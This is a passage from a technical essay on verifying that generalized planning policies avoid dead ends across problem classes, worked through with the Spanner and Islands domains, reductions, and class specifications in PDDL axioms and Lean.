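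The man also has to reach l1 in that problem. The policy allows the step from the shed to l1 because that step changes the features in the same way as the step on the original path from an empty location to his first spanners. Each problem in the table has exactly as many spanners as nuts, so leaving a spanner behind is critical, and the policy is unsafe in that problem.

The three rules from the beginning pass all three checks. If the rule for walking lacks the condition c = 0, the policy fails all three. WRAPPER's second attempt passes the first two and fails the third. It was safe on its training problem, which had the same path and spanners as the third problem but only two nuts, so the man could leave one spanner at l1 and still have enough.

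For the closed class, one must also check the three problems restarted with the man at l1 and the spanner still on the ground. A restarted problem may begin at a location with spanners, so the policy might never have to take the step from an empty location.

The same approach fails for the policy that runs a Turing machine. The policy's two features don't distinguish the step in which the machine halts from its other steps. Small problems contain steps that look the same, but all of them may be harmless. In Spanner, by contrast, every kind of walk that leaves spanners behind is critical in some small problem.

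The finite check for Spanner still rests on a proof about infinitely many problems, but that one proof covers every policy over the features c, d and n. A learning program restricted to these features could train on the three problems, and any policy that was safe on them would be safe on the whole class. A program that chose a different feature would need a new proof.

### When one problem stands in for another

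*Policies that Generalize* (Bonet and Geffner, 2015) gives general conditions under which a policy for one problem also solves another. In one example, a robot cleans a row of cells. It sucks up dirt if the current cell is dirty, and otherwise moves right until it reaches the end. This policy works for a row of any length, and Bonet and Geffner wanted to identify what the rows have in common that makes this possible.

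Their policies choose an action from what the agent observes. To carry a policy over from a small problem P to a large problem Q, one looks for a function h that maps each state of Q to a state of P. The function is a *reduction* if it meets five conditions:

1. Every action applicable in h(s) is also applicable in s.
2. The agent observes the same thing in s and in h(s).
3. If an action applicable in h(s) can lead from s to t in Q, it can lead from h(s) to h(t) in P.
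4. Every initial state of Q maps to an initial state of P.
5. Every state of Q that is not a goal maps to a state of P that is not a goal.

The policy also solves Q if it solves P, h is a reduction, and all the policy's fair runs in Q are finite (their Theorem 5).

The third condition is often too strict for a deterministic P. A long walk in Q may have to map to a single step in P, so P needs extra transitions in which the agent seems to make no progress. Theorem 15 allows extra transitions that use the policy's own action and lead to states the policy already reaches in P. It also requires a reduction only for the states and actions that occur when the agent follows the policy. When P is deterministic, runs in Q may use extra transitions only finitely often.

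Spanner does not fit this setting as written, because its actions name particular spanners and nuts. It does fit if we replace them with three actions, "pick up a spanner here", "walk on" and "tighten a nut", and let the man observe which of c, d and n are zero. For P, take the problem with one location, one spanner and one nut. The policy solves it in four steps. We can then map every larger problem to it:

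| State in the small problem | States of a larger problem that map to it | Extra transitions |
|---|---|---|
| in the shed | before the gate, no spanner here or in his hands | walk and stay in this row |
| at l1, spanner on the ground | before the gate, at least one spanner here | pick up and stay in this row |
| at l1, spanner in hand | before the gate, no spanner here, at least one in his hands | walk and stay in this row, or go back to the row above |
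| at the gate, nut loose | at the gate, at least one nut loose | tighten and stay in this row |
| at the gate, nut tight | at the gate, all nuts tight | none |

All five conditions hold and no run in this class can go on forever, so the policy solves every problem in the class. The first condition is the difficult one. In the small problem, the man can tighten a nut whenever he is at the gate and the nut is loose. In the larger problem, he must also be holding a usable spanner. Showing that he always is requires the inequality u ≥ n, which already proves the policy safe without a reduction.

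A policy that solves the small problem by luck does not meet the conditions. Suppose the man also observes whether he is holding a spanner, and picks one up only if his hands are empty. He solves the problem with one nut. With two nuts, he ends up at the gate with empty hands and a nut still loose. The policy never reaches a state with this observation in the small problem, so the second condition fails.

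Bonet and Geffner use a countdown to show why runs in Q must be finite. An agent lowers a counter by one at each step until it reaches zero. In a faulty version, the counter jumps back to its highest value instead of going from one to zero. Both versions reduce to the same problem with two states, "zero" and "above zero", in which lowering the counter may or may not reach zero. Under fairness, the counter in this small problem eventually reaches zero, but the faulty counter never does. *Generalized Planning* (2019) explains that the small problem captures only the local structure that the larger problems share.

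These theorems concern reaching the goal. For safety alone, we can drop the requirement that runs be finite and replace the fifth condition with one under which every dead end of Q maps to a dead end of P. By Bonet and Geffner's Theorem 3, every run of the policy in Q maps to a run of the policy in P, so if the policy never enters a dead end in P, it never enters one in Q. Checking the new condition requires knowing where the dead ends are in problems of every size.

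### Training on short plans

A recent result comes closer to a guarantee for neural networks. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, study whether transformers, the kind of network behind language models, can learn from short plans to check longer plans with more objects. They prove this is possible in *well-formed* domains, where applying an action always changes the truth value of every atom in its effects. It is also possible if actions only add atoms.

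In a well-formed domain, a network can tell whether an atom is true by counting the actions that added it, adding one if it was true at the start, and subtracting the number of actions that deleted it. If actions can add an atom that is already true, these counts no longer determine the answer, and the network has to find the last action that affected the atom. Sarrof and colleagues show that some domains that are not well-formed fall outside those their theory predicts transformers can learn to check at every length.

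Spanner is well-formed. Walking changes where the man is, picking up a spanner moves it from the ground to his hands, and tightening a nut changes both the nut and the spanner. According to the theory, a transformer can therefore learn to check Spanner plans of any length.

But the guarantee is that a sequence of networks trained on ever longer plans eventually settles on one algorithm. It does not show that any particular network has reached that point. It also covers only checking plans, and a network that checks plans correctly may still choose bad steps when it acts.

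### What would settle it for a given domain

One counterexample is enough to prove that a policy is unsafe. It consists of a problem in the class and a run of the policy on that problem that contains a critical transition. Anyone can replay the run and check that the transition leads from an alive state to a dead end.

Establishing that a policy is safe requires a proof that covers problems of every size, such as an inductive invariant, a reduction to a small problem, or a size limit like the one for Spanner. With a size limit, a program still has to check every step the policy allows and every outcome of each action, in every problem up to the limit.

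The learned Tireworld policy has neither a known counterexample nor a published proof. It uses five features, so one could try to prove a size limit for policies that use those five. If the limit were six objects, a program might finish the remaining check quickly. If it were 60, the number of states would probably make the check impractical, and an invariant would be the better option.

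## Which problems the proof covers

The proof that the three Spanner rules are safe relies on a one-way path, nuts only at its end, and at least as many usable spanners as loose nuts. The domain's PDDL code doesn't require any of these conditions, so it also allows problems that the proof doesn't cover, such as those where the path forks, runs in a circle or has no spanners on it.

### Where the class is defined

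Stein and colleagues point out that PDDL has no way to describe a set of instances. In most of the literature, the class is either a fixed collection of benchmark problems or all the problems that can come from a *generator*, a program that produces random problems. The competition's Spanner generator always builds a one-way path from the shed to the gate, so researchers treat the path as part of Spanner.

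Some restrictions on which problems belong to a class come from convention and aren't written in the PDDL code. *Formal Representations of Classical Planning Domains* (Grundke, Röger and Helmert, 2024) gives the example of Blocksworld, where everyone knows that blocks can't be stacked in a circle but the code doesn't exclude it. Bonet likewise assumes that instances are "well-formed", which means, for example, that a ball is never in two rooms at once.

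Two research groups can use the same domain but study different classes of problems. In Visitall, for example, a robot has to visit the cells of a grid, and some versions allow cells to be missing. A policy proved correct for complete grids may fail on a grid with missing cells.

### A fork in the path

Suppose one-way links lead from the shed to locations A and B, and from each of these to the gate. There is one loose nut at the gate, and the only usable spanner is at B. The man can solve this problem by going through B.

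As before, c is the number of usable spanners on the ground where he stands, d is the number of links to the gate and n is the number of loose nuts. In the shed, c is 0, d is 2 and n is 1, so only the second rule applies, {c = 0, d > 0} ↦ {d↓, c?}. It allows both of his possible steps:

| Step from the shed | c | d | n | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to A | stays at 0 | falls to 1 | stays at 1 | dead end |
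| to B | rises to 1 | falls to 1 | stays at 1 | alive |

The step to A is critical, so the policy is unsafe for any class that includes this problem. The transition constraint {c > 0} ↦ {d↓, c?} forbids the man from walking away from a spanner, but the shed had no spanner, so the constraint doesn't match this step and is unsound for such a class.

The proof by hand fails at the second rule. It relies on the claim that a man who walks on when c is 0 leaves no usable spanner behind. This is true on a single path, but at a fork he can lose access to a spanner at a place he has never visited. Then u, the number of usable spanners he holds or can reach, falls from 1 to 0 while n stays at 1.

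The fork also means that u ≥ n no longer rules out dead ends. Suppose there are two nuts, and A and B have one spanner each. Then u and n are both 2 when the man is in the shed, but he can collect only one spanner.

No other rules over c, d and n would solve this. On a straight path whose first location is empty, the man's only possible first step changes the three features in the same way as the step to A. Any policy that solves both problems therefore needs another feature.

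One candidate is the number o of usable spanners on the ground that the man can no longer reach, with the state constraint {o > 0}. On the original path, o is the number of spanners behind him. On forked maps, the constraint is sound for solvable problems if every location leads to the gate and no link leads out of it. If the man takes a step from an alive state and can still reach every usable spanner on the ground, he can go to the first spanner his old plan would have picked up and continue from there, or go straight to the gate if he already has enough. So a step into a dead end must put a usable spanner permanently out of reach.

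This constraint makes the policy safe, but sometimes too cautious. If A and B each have a spanner and there is only one nut, either step puts a spanner out of reach. The filter rejects both steps, so the man stays in the shed. Without the constraint, the three rules would solve the problem.

The goals a class allows are also part of its definition. Suppose the path is straight, there are two loose nuts and one spanner, and the goal requires only the left nut to be tight. This problem is solvable, but at the gate the third rule lets the man tighten either nut, and if he uses his spanner on the right one, he reaches a dead end. The original class excludes this problem because it has fewer spanners than nuts, but a class of "all solvable Spanner problems" with arbitrary goals would include it.

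### Two assumptions about the islands

Hofmann and Geffner say their result for Islands covers all solvable problems of the domain, but their proof assumes more than solvability. In the full domain, monkeys may block the bridge. The person can move them to a drop location or risk swimming instead.

The learned policy uses three features: whether she is alive, her distance g to the goal, and her distance p to the place that is both the drop location and the start of the bridge. While p is above zero, she moves closer to that place or to the goal. Once p is zero, she either crosses, which lowers g and raises p, or takes a step that changes no feature, which must be moving a monkey. The only constraint is {not alive, p > 0, g > 0}.

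The proof assumes that the drop location is the start of the bridge. Hofmann and Geffner note that this is true in all their instances and that the policy would otherwise be incomplete. Under their definition, a distance is infinite if no object fits its description, so p would be infinite everywhere if the drop location were elsewhere. No step could then lower p, and she might have no permitted way to reach the bridge. She would still be safe, because the constraint would match whenever she might drown.

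The other assumption, which gets less attention, is that nobody can swim from the start of the bridge. The proof uses it to show that the constraint covers every drowning. If a map allowed her to swim from there and she crossed successfully, g would fall and p would rise, as the rule for crossing requires. But if she drowned and the state still recorded her as being at the bridge, p would be zero and the constraint would not match. The filter would therefore let her swim, and the policy would be unsafe.

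The second problem is easy to fix with the constraint {not alive}, which covers every drowning on every map and never blocks a step whose outcomes all leave her alive. The learning program included the two extra conditions because it records the value of every selected feature in the dead ends it encounters.

When an assumption fails, the consequence depends on where the proof used it:

| Assumption | What the proof uses it for | What can happen without it |
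|---|---|---|
| the drop location is the start of the bridge | there is always a permitted step | the person gets stuck |
| nobody can swim from the bridge | the constraint covers every dead end | the person drowns |
| the Spanner path has no forks | walking on preserves u ≥ n | the man reaches the gate without enough spanners |

A policy stuck in an alive state does limited harm. The user can see that it offers no step and call a planner, since the problem still has a solution. After a critical transition, the problem no longer has a solution, so a planner can't help. Anyone who writes such a proof should therefore list its assumptions and mark those on which safety depends.

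### Writing the class down first

One way to make the class explicit is to have the user define it before anyone writes a policy. Stein and colleagues do this with *validity constraints* written in Lean, and they print five examples for Spanner:

- There are at least as many spanners as nuts.
- Links connect only locations.
- No location can be reached from itself.
- Every nut is loose at the start.
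- The goal requires every nut to be tight.

The forked map satisfies all five constraints. The third constraint excludes only cycles, although Stein and colleagues present it as expressing that the locations form a linear sequence. Their printed Spanner program also fails on this map if A comes before B in the list of objects. The program follows the first link it finds, so it sends the man through A and returns a plan that leaves the nut loose.

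The theorem would therefore be false if these constraints were the whole definition. Assuming the printed program is the verified one, the full set must include a constraint that excludes the fork, such as a rule that no location links to two others.

A machine-checked proof guards against defining the class too widely, because no valid proof exists if the class includes a problem that the program doesn't solve. Stein and colleagues make the same point about problems that have no solution.

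A class that is too narrow is harder to notice because it makes the theorem easier to prove. For example, suppose the class also required every location to have an outgoing link. Together with the ban on cycles, this would exclude every finite Spanner problem, since the last location on the path has no outgoing link. The theorem would then be true of any program, including one that always returns an empty plan.

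User-supplied state invariants can narrow the class in the same way, because valid initial states have to satisfy them too. The proof that actions preserve these invariants doesn't show that the invariants hold at the start of every problem the user cares about.

One of these invariants, that every nut is either loose or tightened, contains a small slip. Stein and colleagues write that it makes redundant a separate constraint that no nut starts out tightened. But the "or" in the Lean code is inclusive, so a nut may be both loose and tightened. This allows a few meaningless problems but does no harm, because the program tightens such a nut anyway.

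Grundke and colleagues propose keeping the specification in the planning language itself. PDDL has *axioms*, rules that derive new facts from the facts in a state. Their definition of a domain includes a special predicate, *legal*, and a problem belongs to the domain if the axioms derive *legal* from its initial state. The poster by Grundke and colleagues uses this to exclude circular towers in Blocksworld. For Spanner, similar axioms could exclude cycles and forks:

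- reach(x, y) ← link(x, y) ∨ ∃z (link(x, z) ∧ reach(z, y))
- illegal() ← ∃x reach(x, x)
- illegal() ← ∃x ∃y ∃z (link(x, y) ∧ link(x, z) ∧ y ≠ z)
- legal() ← ¬illegal()

A full definition would need more axioms for where the spanners and nuts are. It would also need to compare the number of spanners with the number of nuts. Axioms of this kind cannot do that by themselves, so Grundke and colleagues also let them use an ordering of the objects, as long as the result is the same for every ordering. The axioms can then pair the first spanner with the first nut, the second with the second, and so on. With an ordering, the axioms can express every property that a program can test in polynomial time.

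All problems in such a domain share one goal formula, such as "every nut is tight". If the goal has to vary, the initial state can contain extra atoms that mark what each problem requires. The axioms can then also check the goal, for example to ensure there are enough spanners for the marked nuts.

For a fixed domain, checking whether a problem is legal takes polynomial time, which is useful but limits the classes that axioms can define. Deciding whether a Sokoban puzzle has a solution is PSPACE-complete, so axioms almost certainly cannot define the class of all solvable Sokoban puzzles. In Lean, a user can define this class by requiring that some valid plan reaches the goal. This definition is short, but it gives the prover little information to use in a proof.

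### Deriving the class from the plan

The alternative is to start with a plan or policy and work out which problems it solves. *Using Abstraction for Generalized Planning* (Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein, 2007) starts from an abstract description of a set of initial states and a goal test, and its algorithm returns generalized plans together with conditions. According to Stein and colleagues, *A new representation and associated algorithms for generalized planning* (Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein, 2011) computes a description of the covered instances jointly with the plan.

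Bonet et al. derive the class from an abstraction. They use a formula for each abstract action, similar to the formulas Bonet derives for each rule. The class contains the problems that fit the abstraction's initial state and goal, and in which each action's formula holds in every reachable state where that action should be applicable. They prove in Theorem 3 that the abstraction is sound for this class.

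In Blocksworld, one of the derived formulas requires every tower to end in a clear block, which excludes circular towers. The method recovers a condition that people normally leave unstated. Bonet gives this as a reason to prefer derived classes, because nobody has to formalize in advance what a well-formed problem is.

The derived class can still be much smaller than intended. In Spanner, the formula for the third rule fails if the man has ignored the policy and reached the gate without a spanner. He can do this in every problem in the original class that has at least one nut, so the derived class would contain none of these problems. The theorem would then be useless, even though it is correct.

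One could instead require the formulas to hold only in states that the policy reaches. The original class would then be covered. So would the forked map with one nut and a spanner at both A and B, but not the one with a spanner only at B. (Bonet et al. leave out distance features, so d would have to become something like the number of locations ahead.)

The obvious way to test whether a problem belongs to the class is to go through its reachable states, which is as much work as checking the policy on that problem directly. If written constraints define the class, checking the initial state and the goal is enough.

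The two approaches can also be combined. In *Directed Search for Generalized Plans Using Classical Planners*, Srivastava, Immerman and colleagues take a class of problems as input and start with an empty plan. They look for a problem in the class that the current plan cannot solve and use it to extend the plan. If the class included forked paths, the search could reveal that the plan fails on them.

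### When the domain is wrong

Both approaches take the PDDL domain as given. Stein and colleagues' guarantee applies to plans that are valid according to the PDDL code, whether or not the actions in that code match what happens in the workshop.

The proof succeeds because tightening a nut always works in the PDDL domain. But if a real spanner sometimes breaks before the nut is tight, a man who has collected every spanner may still end up with a loose nut and nothing to tighten it with. Changing the class of initial states doesn't correct this, because the error is in how the domain defines the tightening action.

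Other errors only get the policy stuck. If the man's bag has room for only five spanners and he finds a sixth, the first rule requires him to pick it up, which he can't do. The second rule doesn't apply while there is a spanner on the ground. He stops where he is, although five spanners may be enough for the job.

### Checking that the class is the intended one

No theorem can show that a written class matches an intention that nobody has written down. There are several ways to look for a mismatch, though:

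- **Check known problems against the constraints.** If the competition's generator produces a problem that the constraints reject, the class is too narrow. This also shows that the constraints don't contradict each other, since at least one problem has to satisfy them. Where the generator is the accepted definition, one could go further and prove that everything it produces satisfies the constraints.
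- **List small problems that satisfy the constraints.** With four locations, one nut and one spanner, a program could go through every possible arrangement of links. Under the five printed Spanner constraints, it would soon produce the fork. Grundke and colleagues envision a generator that creates random problems from any formal domain definition, which would make such surprises easier to find.
- **Remove one assumption at a time.** If the proof still goes through, the class was narrower than it had to be. If it fails, the failing step shows whether the assumption matters for safety or only for reaching the goal.
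- **Compare independent specifications.** Two people can write down the class separately and have a program search for small problems on which they disagree.

The user can also check whether each new problem satisfies the constraints before running the policy. If it does, the theorem applies. If it doesn't, as with a forked path, the user can call a planner or verify the policy on that problem alone. This check makes it less important for the class to include every problem that might come up.

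The check can't reveal errors in the action schemas. To find those, someone has to carry out the actions and compare the results with the states the domain predicts. A thousand successful uses of a spanner make it unlikely that spanners often break, but they don't show that spanners never break.
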